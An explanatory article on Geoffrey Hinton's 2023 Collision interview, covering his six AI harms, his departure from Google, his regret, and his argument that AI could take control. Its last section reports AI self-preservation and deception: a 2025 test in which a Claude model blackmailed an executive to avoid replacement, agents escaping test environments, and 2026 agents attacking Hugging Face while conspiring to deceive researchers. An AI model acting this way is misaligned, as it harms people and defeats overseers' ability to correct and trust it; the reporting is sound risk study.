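# Geoffrey Hinton's interview with Nicholas Thompson at Collision, Toronto, June 2023

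## The interview, its record and the six harms Hinton listed

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist whose research on neural networks helped lead to today's artificial intelligence. On Wednesday 28 June 2023, about eight weeks after the news that he had left Google, he gave an interview at Collision, a technology conference in Toronto. The interviewer was Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of the American magazine *The Atlantic*. Hinton named six harms AI may do, from biased software to the loss of human control, and discussed what, if anything, people could do about them.

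Hinton was 75 at the time and an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. In 2012, he and two of his students built a neural network that could identify objects in photographs, and they sold it to Google. *World entering ‘period of uncertainty’ as AI makes advances*, Deschamps's report on the interview for the news agency The Canadian Press, put the price at $44 million. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the press often calls the three men the "godfathers of AI". He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, after the interview. Thompson, a journalist, edited *Wired* before he moved to *The Atlantic* in 2021.

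A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. It learns by adjusting numbers called weights, which set the strengths of the connections and hold whatever the network has learned. A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released seven months before the interview, runs on one. A multimodal model learns from images, video or sound as well as text.

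For superintelligence, Boran, in *Godfather of AI*, the organiser's own write-up of the interview, borrows a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. (Boran explains it as extinction only, but the sentences she and others quote from Hinton are mostly about control.)

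### The occasion

Collision was the North American event of Web Summit, which also runs a large annual technology conference in Lisbon. It ran from 27 to 29 June at the Enercare Centre, an exhibition hall. On the opening day, the City of Toronto (2023) welcomed "more than 40,000" visitors. In the organiser's recap, *What did you miss at Collision 2023?*, MaeveH (2023) put attendance at more than 36,000, from 118 countries. Toronto kept the conference for one more year before it moved to Vancouver under the Web Summit name, as Lewis (2024) reported in *Collision 2024*.

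Hinton and Thompson spoke on the main stage to a full room. Some people sat on the floor after the seats ran out, according to CTV News' *'Godfather of AI' shares 6 ways the tech might harm humans*. A report carried by Arab News describes the conference's attendees as startup founders, investors and tech workers, most of them hoping to learn "how to ride the AI wave". A few hours earlier, Deschamps wrote, Hinton had walked the conference floor unrecognised, wearing an N95 mask and with his name tag turned backwards. He stopped at the booth of the Vector Institute, an AI research body he co-founded, which had learned that morning that Ontario would give it up to $27 million.

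Most other speakers were more optimistic than Hinton, and The Peak (2023), a Canadian business newsletter, described the mood among founders as "all upside". Colin Murdoch, chief business officer of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, talked about weather forecasting and climate change, and said that AI was already solving some of the world's toughest problems. Morgan McGuire, chief scientist of the game platform Roblox, said its generative tools had "closed the gap" between new creators and veterans, as Engadget's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton isn't convinced good AI will triumph* (2023) reported. Murdoch also wanted AI to be "safe, ethical and inclusive", and McGuire pointed to content moderation and diverse training data as safeguards. But the concerns executives raised tended to be those of customers. Adam Selipsky, who ran Amazon's cloud business, told the conference that he had spoken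 to at least ten technology chiefs at big companies who had banned ChatGPT because it was not secure.

### The record, and where the reports disagree

Web Summit released the conversation as an episode of its podcast *The Next Stage* on 14 November 2023, according to its episode listing (Web Summit, 2023). The organiser's page for the episode, *Godfather of AI on surviving the AI revolution* (marie), has the audio and a few quotations about jobs, but no transcript. This account of what Hinton said therefore relies on written reports from journalists who covered the session, one from his university, and Boran's.

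This interview is easy to confuse with others. Thompson has interviewed Hinton at other events, and at least one of those sessions has a transcript, Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*. Hinton returned to Collision in June 2024, where he spoke with the novelist Stephen Marche and gave a different list of dangers.

The reports of the 2023 session mostly agree, but this is slightly less reassuring than it seems because CTV News drew partly on Canadian Press material. Only some of the differences between the reports matter.

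The most important difference between the accounts is a single noun. Hinton argued that AI systems may well become smarter than people, and that they may then "develop the goal of taking control". Between those steps, *Six Areas of Concern from the ‘Godfather of AI’* (Hall, 2023) has him saying that they may well have "thoughts of their own", while Deschamps, CTV News, IT World Canada and the University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves* have "goals of their own". "Goals" is almost certainly right, because Hinton's next step was that control is useful for reaching other goals. That would give a system a reason to seek control only if it already had goals, so his argument would not work with "thoughts".

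Hall's report also differs from the others on war, saying that battle robots make it easier for "rich companies" to invade poor countries. IT World Canada and Charles's *The ‘Godfather Of AI’ Issues Another Concerning Warning About Its Dangers* both have "rich countries", and both follow it with a sentence about "dead citizens coming home", which only makes sense for countries. The error matters because it turns a claim about states and their voters into a claim about corporate conquest.

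On fake news, Hall has Hinton calling it "very hard" to try to mark everything fake as fake, where Arab News and Engadget have "important". The first is an admission of difficulty and the second is a recommendation. He probably meant the second, because even in Hall's version he goes on to say that it would be better if we could. (He doubted that it was feasible as well, but he said so separately.)

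The reports also differ on Hinton's answer to LeCun, who expects well-intentioned AI to overpower malicious AI. In the Canadian Press, University of Toronto and Engadget versions, Hinton is not convinced that a good AI trying to stop a bad one "can get control". In the CTV News version, he is not convinced that a good AI trying to stop a bad one from getting control "will win". Both wordings express the same doubt, but CTV's applies "control" to the bad AI instead of the good one, which would matter to a reader who wants to know whether Hinton pictured a benevolent machine in charge.

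The last discrepancy is harder to settle. Hinton feared that the gains from AI would go to people who are already wealthy. Arab News quotes him as saying that this would make the rich richer "and not the poorer", which is ungrammatical but seems to mean that poorer people would get no share. Engadget has "and the poor poorer", which means they would become worse off. With only one report for each wording, the weaker claim, that poorer people would not gain, is safer to attribute to him.

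### Six harms, four of them short of the apocalypse

The university's report lists the six harms as bias and discrimination, unemployment, online echo chambers, fake news, battle robots, and existential risk to humanity. But at the end of the session, Hinton said that he and Thompson had not discussed AI's good uses, such as those in medicine and climate change, and he called progress in AI inevitable and "probably good".

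Hinton advised young people to take up plumbing as a response to unemployment, and he wanted far more research into how AI might try to take control as a response to existential risk. He was much more confident of a remedy for some of the other four harms than for others.

#### Bias

A biased system treats some groups of people worse than others, usually because its training data contains the same bias. CTV News gives an example from December 2022, when a Twitter user showed that ChatGPT had written code that classified only white or Asian men as good scientists. OpenAI later changed the response.

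Hinton worried least about bias, which he called "relatively easy to fix" compared with the other harms. He proposed freezing the system's behaviour, analysing it, and adjusting the parameters to correct any problems found. A network's behaviour can be frozen, unlike a human recruiter's, because its weights stay the same after training until somebody changes them. A tester can run the same network on thousands of job applications, alter only the applicant's name or sex, and count how often the answer changes.

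*Existential risk of AI is ‘not just science fiction’* (Hemmadi, 2023) also quotes Hinton as saying that the target should be a system that is "significantly less biased than what it's replacing", rather than a completely unbiased one. That is a sensible engineering target, since the program would usually replace people who are biased themselves. But it is more demanding than it seems, because someone has to decide which measure of unfairness counts and then measure the bias of the old arrangement, which may be a few dozen managers who kept no records. A program that is somewhat fairer than the average manager can also make the same mistake in every office at once, whereas a rejected applicant could once have tried another manager.

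Hemmadi notes that other AI experts had criticised Hinton for drawing attention away from bias by talking about existential risk. Hinton acknowledged on stage that bias was already doing harm, but he also called it easy to fix, which was unlikely to persuade those critics. The reports mention no case in which he demonstrated the method.

#### Echo chambers

An echo chamber is a part of the internet where people mostly meet opinions like their own, and so grow surer of them. Hinton acknowledged that the problem is older than language models. He said that large companies want clicks and people click on what makes them "indignant", so the companies keep showing it to them. The material gets "more and more extreme", in the words Hall quotes, until users are closed off from other views. Hall reports the phrase "warring echo chambers" for the result, in which each rival camp sees its own stream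 of content.

AI adds volume and more precise targeting to this. A program trained on human emotion could choose the most enraging item for each reader, and a language model could write one if it did not exist yet. Tom Verrilli, chief product officer of the streaming site Twitch, made a similar point at the same conference without mentioning existential danger. He described one possible future of "algorithmically powered tribal networks" full of machine-made content for lonely consumption, and he observed that free distribution also lets people troll for free.

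Hinton offered little in the way of a remedy. Engadget reports that he thought a language model might help to end echo chambers, but that he put more weight on changes in company policy. According to CTV News, he left open whether AI would ease or worsen the problem. If his diagnosis is right, company policy is the right thing to change, because the problem comes from what the companies are paid for. But that also makes them unlikely to change it on their own, and no report has him saying what would make them do so.

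#### Fake news

Hinton wanted AI-generated fakes to carry a mark, and he compared them to counterfeit money. Arab News reports that he likened the mark to the watermark that central banks put into banknotes. According to CTV News, he said that governments have made it an offence to knowingly use or keep counterfeit money, and that they should do something similar for AI-generated content that deliberately misleads.

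To forge a banknote, a forger has to copy a watermark that shows the note is genuine. A mark showing that a video is AI-generated would be much easier to get around, because the forger would only have to remove it or use a tool that never adds it. The criminal law is the stronger half of the comparison, because it applies to the person who passes the fake on, but a prosecutor has to prove that the person knew it was fake. Hinton was openly unsure of the whole idea and did not know whether marking everything was technically possible.

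In June 2023 European lawmakers were still negotiating the EU's AI Act, including a proposed rule on marking AI output. Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said at Collision on the day of the interview that Europe would probably have nothing in place until 2026. The EU adopted the Act in 2024. Its Article 50 requires companies that make generative systems to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form, and those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. European law therefore now includes the labelling half of Hinton's proposal. Unlike counterfeiting law, which makes it a crime to keep or pass on fake banknotes, the Act does not make it a crime to keep or pass on a fake.

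CTV News' *Job losses and killer robots* (2024) reports that in his second Collision talk Hinton suggested another approach, in which somebody would pay for advertisements containing a very convincing fake video that ends by telling viewers it is fake. He compared this to inoculation. It avoids the main weakness of labels, which is that they depend on the forger's cooperation, but people who learn to doubt fake videos may start to doubt real ones too. In the same talk he listed surveillance, cybercrime and bioterrorism among the dangers, but not bias or echo chambers.

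#### Battle robots

Hinton used "battle robots" to mean lethal autonomous weapons, machines that select and attack targets without a human deciding each time. He raised them when Thompson asked whether a chatbot built by good people and trained on good books would have a bias towards good. Hinton agreed, but said that AI trained by bad people, "such as Putin", would have a bias towards bad. He added that defence departments were already working on robots whose main purpose is to kill.

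Hinton's argument applies even to robots that simply do what their government tells them, without superintelligence or intentions of their own, so someone who thinks the takeover scenario is fantasy can still accept every step. A government that wants to invade a poorer country faces opposition at home when its own soldiers die, because their families and neighbours notice. Replacing the soldiers with robots would remove that barrier and make more wars politically possible, and Hinton said the military-industrial complex "would love that". The weak point is the assumption that dead soldiers really do restrain governments. Putin is an awkward example for it, because Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with human troops.

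Hinton suggested a treaty along the lines of the Geneva Conventions, the agreements that protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians in war. He wanted it soon, but Engadget reports that he feared society would rein in the robots only after seeing "just how awful" they were. The present Geneva Conventions date from 1949, after the Second World War. He also did not see how anyone could stop defence departments from building the robots in the meantime.

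Hinton had been asking for rules on autonomous weapons for nearly a decade. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a ban, records that he endorsed an open letter in October 2013 against weapons that decide on violent force without human control, and that he signed a larger appeal in July 2015. In May 2023, states met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. After ten years of deliberation, they still had not produced any international law on autonomous weapons. The EU's AI Act does not regulate these weapons either, because it exempts military uses.

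Autonomous weapons have moved faster. In 2023 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, was already calling fully autonomous killer drones "a logical and inevitable next step". *Russia Now Using Fully AI-Controlled Drones to Kill Ukrainian Civilians* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Ukrainian commanders said in August 2026 that Russia was using such drones, flown by an experimental AI system, against civilians. The commanders are a party to the war, and it is hard for those under attack to establish that a drone is fully autonomous. Still, the report fits what Hinton said defence departments would do.

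Hinton's view of a ban on lethal autonomous weapons has since shifted. He used to believe that people should try very hard to prevent them, but *‘Godfather of AI’ Says War in Ukraine Changed His View* (2026) reports that he told NBC News in June 2026 that the matter was "more complicated than I used to think" and that the war in Ukraine had changed his mind. In Toronto he had considered the weapons from the side of a rich invader. In Ukraine the invaded country also relies heavily on drones, and a ban would bind it too.

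## Why Hinton was speaking out, and whether he regretted his work

Hinton had wanted rules on autonomous weapons for nearly ten years, but his fear that AI itself might take control was only about six months old when he spoke in Toronto. That fear came largely from a technical argument about how digital machines learn.

### From alarm to public warning

Hinton told Thompson in May 2024 that he became "acutely aware" of the existential threat at the beginning of 2023. Around March he began talking to other people who were scared of it, and they encouraged him to go public, according to Digital Watch's machine-made transcript. ChatGPT had also been making him uneasy. Joshua Rothman's November 2023 profile of Hinton for *The New Yorker*, which Scanlan republished with notes, describes him asking ChatGPT to explain a joke he had written in reply to an interview request, "Fox News is an oxy moron".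 ChatGPT missed the pun at first, but Hinton was astonished when, after a hint about the gap between the two words, it worked out the comparison with OxyContin, an addictive painkiller.

Hinton also told CBS in March that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less (quoted in Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*).

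*The New York Times* published its interview with Hinton on 1 May and reported that he had left Google to speak freely about the risks. Lazarus, who wrote *The godfather of AI* (2023), met him ten minutes after the news appeared, and Hinton said that he had been unable to sleep for months. The same day, Hinton posted a correction on Twitter, denying that he had left to criticise Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes him as saying that he wanted to talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google". This motive differs slightly from wanting to criticise Google, because a senior employee who says that AI may end humanity embarrasses the company even if he never mentions it, while a retired one can say so with less trouble.

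On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no measures, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it.

Hinton did not sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter in March, which asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Boran writes that he signed it, along with Elon Musk, but the *Times* reported on 1 May that he had not, and Prakash reported the same. Hinton told the *Times* that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. He gave Rothman another reason: "China's not going to stop developing it for six months."

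The mistake matters because it credits Hinton with a policy he thought unworkable. He did share some of the letter's aim, since he told the *Times* that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that in October 2026 Hinton joined 400 scientists in making a more specific demand, for a global body to contain AI.

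### His accounts of leaving Google

Hinton's own later accounts of why he left his job give more weight to retirement than the popular account, in which he quit to warn the world. Fortune (2023) reported that he had resigned "specifically to share his concerns", and the University of Toronto gave a similar reason in its report on Collision. But Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he was already citing his age as part of the explanation in a talk two days after the *Times* interview.

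A year later he told Thompson that he had left for several reasons. One was that he was 75 and thought he should retire anyway, and talking about the dangers was "another reason". Ma (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*, reports that he went further in September 2025, when he denied to the *Financial Times* that he had quit in order to speak more freely. He said that he had been 75, could no longer program as well as he used to, and had not watched a lot of what was on Netflix. "Since I am leaving anyway", he had thought, he could talk about the risks.

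This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 interview, in which he also said that he "made a decision to leave Google so that I could speak freely". Most likely, he was ready to retire and timed his departure so that he could speak. If so, his departure is somewhat weaker evidence that he meant his warning, because at 75 and about to retire, he gave up less than a researcher who abandons a career to issue one. His reasons for leaving don't affect whether the warning is correct.

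### Why he came to think digital intelligence was better

In his last years at Google, Hinton was trying to make AI use less power. An ordinary AI system stores its weights as numbers in memory. He wanted chips in which each weight would be a physical property of the connection, as in a brain. He told Rothman that this would cut the power needed from a megawatt to thirty watts. But nobody could copy the weights from one chip to another. Each machine would "have to go to school", and what it had learned would be lost with the hardware. Hinton called this "mortal computing".

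While he was working on it, he became convinced that digital machines had an advantage that such chips would throw away. The process he described to Thompson in 2024 goes like this:

1. Engineers load the same weights onto many computers. Because the computers are digital, every copy of the model behaves identically.
2. Each copy processes a different part of the training data and computes a gradient, a list showing how much its error would rise if each weight rose slightly.
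3. The computers average their gradients.
4. Every copy changes its weights by the same amounts, in the direction that reduces the average error. The copies therefore stay identical, and each has now learned from data that only the others processed.

If N copies share the weights w, and copy i computes the gradient gᵢ, the new weights are w − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N, where η is a small number that sets the step size. One machine could get the same result by working through all N parts of the data before changing its weights, but it would take about N times as long.

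People cannot pool their learning in this way, because no two brains are wired the same and a connection strength from one would mean nothing in another, so they have to use language. Hinton told Thompson that one person produces sentences, and the other tries to work out how to change the connections in his own brain so that he might have said them. In the talk that Brown covered, Hinton gave the example of quantum mechanics, which one person can teach another only through "a long, painful process".

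Hinton put the machines' rate of sharing at "trillions of bits". That is about right for a model with a trillion weights, because at 16 bits per weight, each copy contributes 16 trillion bits to a round of averaging. If the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per letter is right, a twenty-word English sentence carries about 100 bits. One copy's contribution therefore equals about 160 billion sentences, and a speaker who produced one every five seconds would need about 25,000 years to say them all.

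These figures overstate the machines' advantage, since much of a gradient is noise and a single sentence can hold a result that took someone a lifetime to find. A book can also reach millions of readers. But even if only one in a million of the gradient's bits were useful, it would still carry more than 100,000 times as much useful information as the sentence.

For 50 years Hinton had believed that making artificial networks more like the brain would make them better. This was reasonable, because the brain was the only network known to learn really complicated things, so any difference from it looked like a defect. He even found backpropagation, the method that computes the gradients used to train networks, "unsatisfying intellectually", and he and his co-authors had conceded in 1986 that it was not a plausible account of how brains learn.

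The ability to copy weights gave machines an advantage that his own project would have removed. He concluded that digital systems were "just a better form of intelligence" and would overtake people sooner than he had thought. He later gave the same explanation on a podcast with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, saying this idea was what "got me really nervous" at the beginning of 2023, according to The Singju Post's transcript. On its own, the argument shows only that machines may come to know far more than people, not that they would want control.

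The best objection is that the brain uses both data and energy much more efficiently. LeCun told Rothman that any teenager can learn to drive in twenty hours with hardly any supervision, whereas self-driving cars had needed hundreds of thousands of hours of training. If intelligence means learning a lot from a little data, the brain is still a better learner than the machine, which has simply been trained on more data.

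Hinton accepted the point about energy, which was the whole reason for his chip project. But the objection is mainly about cost, and a rich company can pay for the electricity. On data, he replied that language models have far fewer connections than a brain yet hold a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. He took this as a sign that their learning method might be better than the brain's. He also told *MIT Technology Review* that the fair comparison was between a person and an already trained model, because it can learn a new task quickly.

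The reply about connections doesn't really answer LeCun's objection, because it concerns how much knowledge a network can hold, not how much experience it needs. The comparison with a trained model is better, since a teenager who starts driving lessons has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move. Sharing also helps, because a fleet of cars can pool its hours on the road, while each teenager has to start again. Sharing should help least with skills that machines can practise only slowly and expensively in the physical world, which fits Hinton's advice to young people to become plumbers.

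### Did he regret it?

Hinton's answers about whether he regrets his work seem to contradict each other, but regret can mean several things. A person might mean that he would choose differently in the same position, that he thinks his choice was reasonable but wishes things had turned out otherwise, or that he feels guilty because he thinks he did something wrong.

Hinton came closest to guilt in May 2023. The *Times* reported that a part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he had not. People usually make excuses when they think they may have done wrong, and calling this one "normal" suggested that he did not find it very convincing. The headline on Prakash's article dropped the "part", which made the claim stronger.

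At Collision, eight weeks later, he sounded quite different. "I love this stuff," he said, in Engadget's report. "How can you not love making intelligent things?" He was certain that he would be working on multimodal models if he had not quit. He could have loved the work and still regretted its outcome, but saying he would otherwise still be doing it fits badly with regret about having chosen it. None of the written reports of the session quotes a direct answer about regret, and there is no published transcript to show whether Thompson asked about it.

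His enthusiasm may also help to explain how the field got into the position he was warning about. When Thompson asked him in 2024 what a breakthrough feels like, he said that researchers get "a lot of joy" from a dramatic new capability, and that he was not sure they get as much from working on safety. (He was less cheerful about his own career with Rothman, whom he told that there was joy in science "but it was mostly anxiety".)

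In his profile of Hinton, published that November, Rothman states flatly that Hinton does not regret his work. Hinton had recently sent a journalist a link to Edith Piaf's "Non, Je Ne Regrette Rien". He defended his choice to do the work by saying that nobody had expected the technology to succeed when he began, or to move so quickly once it was succeeding. In the same profile, however, he said that it was "not unreasonable" to think people would be better off without AI, just as they might have been better off without fossil fuels.

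He kept to this position after he won the Nobel Prize in October 2024. The Jordan Times described him as "talking of regret rather than success", but it quoted him as saying "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again", after which he worried about the overall consequences. In December, CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reported that he had no "guilty regret", meaning regret for doing something he knew at the time he should not do.

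He did wish that he had thought about safety earlier, and he said the same in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) when asked what he could have done differently. This is the nearest he has come since 2023 to regretting a choice, although he regrets neglecting the danger rather than building the networks. He also mentioned in the Nobel interview that Alan Turing had written in the early 1950s about machines becoming smarter than people. Ignorance is therefore a weaker defence than it first appears, because the warning was in print two decades before Hinton started his doctorate. He had assumed that superintelligence was a long way off and that thinking about it could wait.

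*Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (Sun, 2025) has Hinton's fullest answer. He said he did not feel guilty because he had expected AI to be mainly good and had not been very aware of the risks. He did "regret a bit" that it was coming faster than expected, perhaps too fast for people to work out how to coexist with it. He also said that without him things might have been delayed by "a week or two". This repeats his excuse from May 2023, but now he seemed to mean it. The estimate is probably too modest, because Hinton told Rothman that very few people at good universities worked on neural networks in the early years, and losing him could have delayed such a small field by much more than two weeks. The excuse also doesn't settle whether he was guilty, since an act can be wrong even if somebody else would have done it.

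Hinton's bleakest statement is also the most recent. In November 2026, TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’* quoted the words in its title, apparently from an interview with *The Guardian*. They suggest he may wish things had gone differently for humanity as a whole, but leave open whether he thinks he should have chosen another career. He told Rothman something similar in 2023, but then he was calling the view reasonable for somebody to hold, whereas in 2026 he put it forward himself, still with a "might".

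## Could AI take control? Hinton and his critics

The danger Hinton most wanted to publicise in 2023 was that AI might take control from people. The reports of his Collision interview give the argument in pieces, but it has five steps:

1. People are "just a big neural net", so an artificial neural network should be able to do everything they can.
2. AI will "quite likely" become smarter than people.
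3. It will quite likely have goals of its own.
4. Control makes almost any goal easier to reach, so AI may well try to get it.
5. An AI with good aims may fail to stop one with bad aims.

CTV News left out a condition that Hinton attached to the first step of his argument. When Thompson asked whether there was anything a model would never be able to do, Hinton said no, according to Boran, provided that the model also learned from vision and from "picking things up". Even with that condition, the step proves only that a machine with human abilities is possible. Engineers might still take a century to build one, or find that language models are the wrong place to start. To argue that such a machine was close, Hinton needed evidence of what language models could already do.

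### The paint puzzle

Deschamps reports that Hinton used a puzzle on stage. The rooms in a house are blue, yellow or white, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. The task was to advise an owner who wanted every room white within two years. The model's answer was to paint the blue rooms, because blue won't fade to white.

The white rooms need nothing. Neither do the yellow rooms, because they will turn white within one year and the limit is two years. The solver has to assume that blue paint doesn't fade, because the puzzle doesn't cover that. Repainting the yellow rooms would also work but would waste paint, and part of the test is whether the solver notices this. "It knew what I should do and it knew why," Hinton said.

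One right answer is weak evidence, since the model might have met a similar puzzle in training. A better test would change the numbers. If yellow took three years to fade, the yellow rooms would need painting too, and a model that had only learned the pattern of the answer would probably miss that. Hinton claimed only that language models could do "little bits of reasoning" and said that he didn't really understand why.

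Hinton had a more general reason for thinking that language models understand what they read. In TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, a 2025 interview, he explained that old autocomplete programs kept a table of common phrases, so that "fish and" led to "chips". No such table can supply the first word of a good answer to an unfamiliar question, and he argued that a model has to understand the question to predict that word well.

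He also said that a language model that learns the moves of a board game develops an internal model of the board without ever seeing it. Kenneth Li and colleagues had shown this in 2022 with Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its moves changed to suit the altered position. This is better evidence than the paint puzzle because the researchers looked inside the network instead of judging its answers. But an Othello board has only 64 squares, so a model of it is far simpler than a model of the world would be.

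### How capable AI will become

Hinton expected AI to overtake people mainly because copies of a model can pool what they learn. LeCun doubted that language models would do so. In July 2025 Thompson raised LeCun's objections with Hinton in another public interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). The objections were that language models have no model of the world, learn mostly from text and cannot plan, so they are too limited to be very dangerous.

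Hinton replied that they were improving in all those areas. Thompson then raised *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple in which reasoning models failed as logic puzzles got harder. Hinton thought people were drawing "entirely the wrong lesson" from it. A person who solves easy problems and gives up on hard ones is not very good at reasoning, but nobody would say he can't reason at all.

Results since then have favoured Hinton. That same month, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI has since solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. LeCun's point about text has held up better, and Hinton partly shares it. He told TMTPost that learning about the world from language alone is possible but inefficient. Progress has also been uneven. When Hinton asked GPT-5, OpenAI's main model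 of 2025, whether he had won a Nobel Prize, it wrongly answered that he hadn't, and then that he was confusing the prize with the Turing Award.

Sarah Guo, founder of the investment firm Conviction, made a simpler objection at Collision, that the whole discussion was premature. BetaKit's *AI risks* reports that she asked what the path to existential risk was "in any near term". Borrowing a line from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, she compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. At its best, the argument is that preparing too early wastes effort. Safety rules written today for a Martian city would mostly be useless, because nobody knows what the city will be like.

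Hinton's five steps do describe a path, though without dates. Guo's comparison also depends on the danger being remote, and it is weaker now than in 2023. Mars is still uninhabited, but AI companies have had to report agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) breaking out of their test environments.

### Whether dangerous goals arise by themselves

LeCun's second objection, as Thompson relayed it, was that somebody would have to design bad intentions into a machine. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a related point in a September 2026 interview with the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein. According to 董's Chinese report on the interview, *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, Huang said that AI is software with an objective and no will of its own.

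Hinton's argument assumes only that an AI has a goal. He gave the example of travelling from Switzerland to North America, which requires getting to an airport first. He called this a subgoal, a goal adopted because it helps to reach another. Gaining power and staying switched on are useful subgoals for almost any goal. He told Thompson that self-preservation "would be figured out by" language models rather than being an instinct.

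The argument's weak point is that something can be useful without being worth the trouble. A program that books hotel rooms would gain very little from taking control of the hotel, and trying to do so would probably get it switched off. The argument works best for a capable agent with a large, open-ended task. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports such an example, which Hinton gave in September 2026. A moderately intelligent AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better.

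Hinton thought that greater intelligence might be reassuring, but only if the AI's main concern were human well-being, whereas the main concern of present systems is "whatever goal you give them". An AI can understand what somebody meant and still do something else.

*Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (Hogg, 2023) reports that Hinton predicted in October 2023 that AI would learn to manipulate people to stop them from switching it off. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested a very similar scenario in 2025. Its researchers gave a model access to the email of an invented company. Some messages said that an executive was about to replace the model, and others revealed that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic reported "at least some willingness" to do harmful things of this kind in systems from every major provider it tested,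 in an account reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

Nobody had told the models to use blackmail, which counts against LeCun's claim that bad behaviour has to be designed in. But the researchers had planted the secret and left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. In a control version, with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, no model misbehaved. At the time, Anthropic knew of no case of such behaviour outside experiments. The test shows that this behaviour can arise without anybody intending it, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen in ordinary work.

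Hinton gave Thompson two explanations for the blackmail without separating them. He said the model had picked up the idea from text on the internet, and that it had worked out that it couldn't reach its goals if somebody turned it off. The distinction matters because better training text could stop a model from copying villains in fiction, but a model that has worked out the value of survival for itself may well do so again.

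OpenAI's incidents in 2026 had real victims. In July, hundreds of its agents took part in a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton noted that the agents' task was to work out how to exploit a software flaw, but that they had also collaborated and conspired to deceive the researchers. Ma writes that OpenAI disclosed more hacks in September, some of which happened after it had added safeguards.

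The task already involved hacking, so the agents did not come up with that idea unprompted. Their concealment is stronger evidence for Hinton's argument, which predicts it because hiding from the researchers helps an agent finish almost any task they might interrupt. The argument doesn't require agents to want power for its own sake, and nothing in Ma's account suggests that these agents did.

### Whether good AI can stop bad AI

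LeCun called AI "an amplifier of human intelligence" in June 2023 and said better things happen when people are smarter. If well-meaning people also have most of the computing power, their AI should be able to overpower a criminal's, much as police usually outnumber criminals. Hinton told Thompson at Collision that he was not convinced.

By July 2025 Hinton seemed to have moved towards LeCun's view. He wanted international research institutes to work on making the most powerful AIs benevolent, so that they could keep control of malevolent ones "because we won't be able to". But LeCun expected this to happen, while Hinton was describing what he wanted researchers to achieve. Hinton had come to see good AI as the only defence available, without becoming much more confident that it would work.

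Hinton did change his mind about who should be in charge. At Collision he wanted to stop AI from taking control. In August 2025 he instead proposed giving AI a "maternal instinct", because a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." He told TMTPost that only other AI mothers could restrain a rogue AI mother. A baby's influence over its mother depends entirely on her caring about it, so the proposal gives up most human control and relies on AI's kindness. Hinton offered no method for producing that kindness.

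Huang thinks ordinary engineering will be enough. Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that Huang saw problems of containment and alignment in the Hugging Face attack. Containment means isolating agents during tests, and alignment, in his account, means forbidding software to pursue its objective in certain ways. He said that if laboratories could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

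Engineers do make dangerous machines safe, but they usually learn how by studying failures. Hinton answered, in the *Guardian* interview that Constantin covers, that "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance". Hinton and Huang therefore differ mainly about whether engineers will learn enough from smaller failures before a fatal one. Everybody survived the Hugging Face attack, so engineers could learn from it, as Huang's method is supposed to work, but OpenAI's first round of fixes did not prevent more hacks.

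### The charge of distraction

The day before Hinton's interview, *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop it, and that this attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also complained that executives and technologists were dominating the discussion and other people were being left out. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, had made a similar case in May, naming Hinton and warning against science fiction "dressed up as science".

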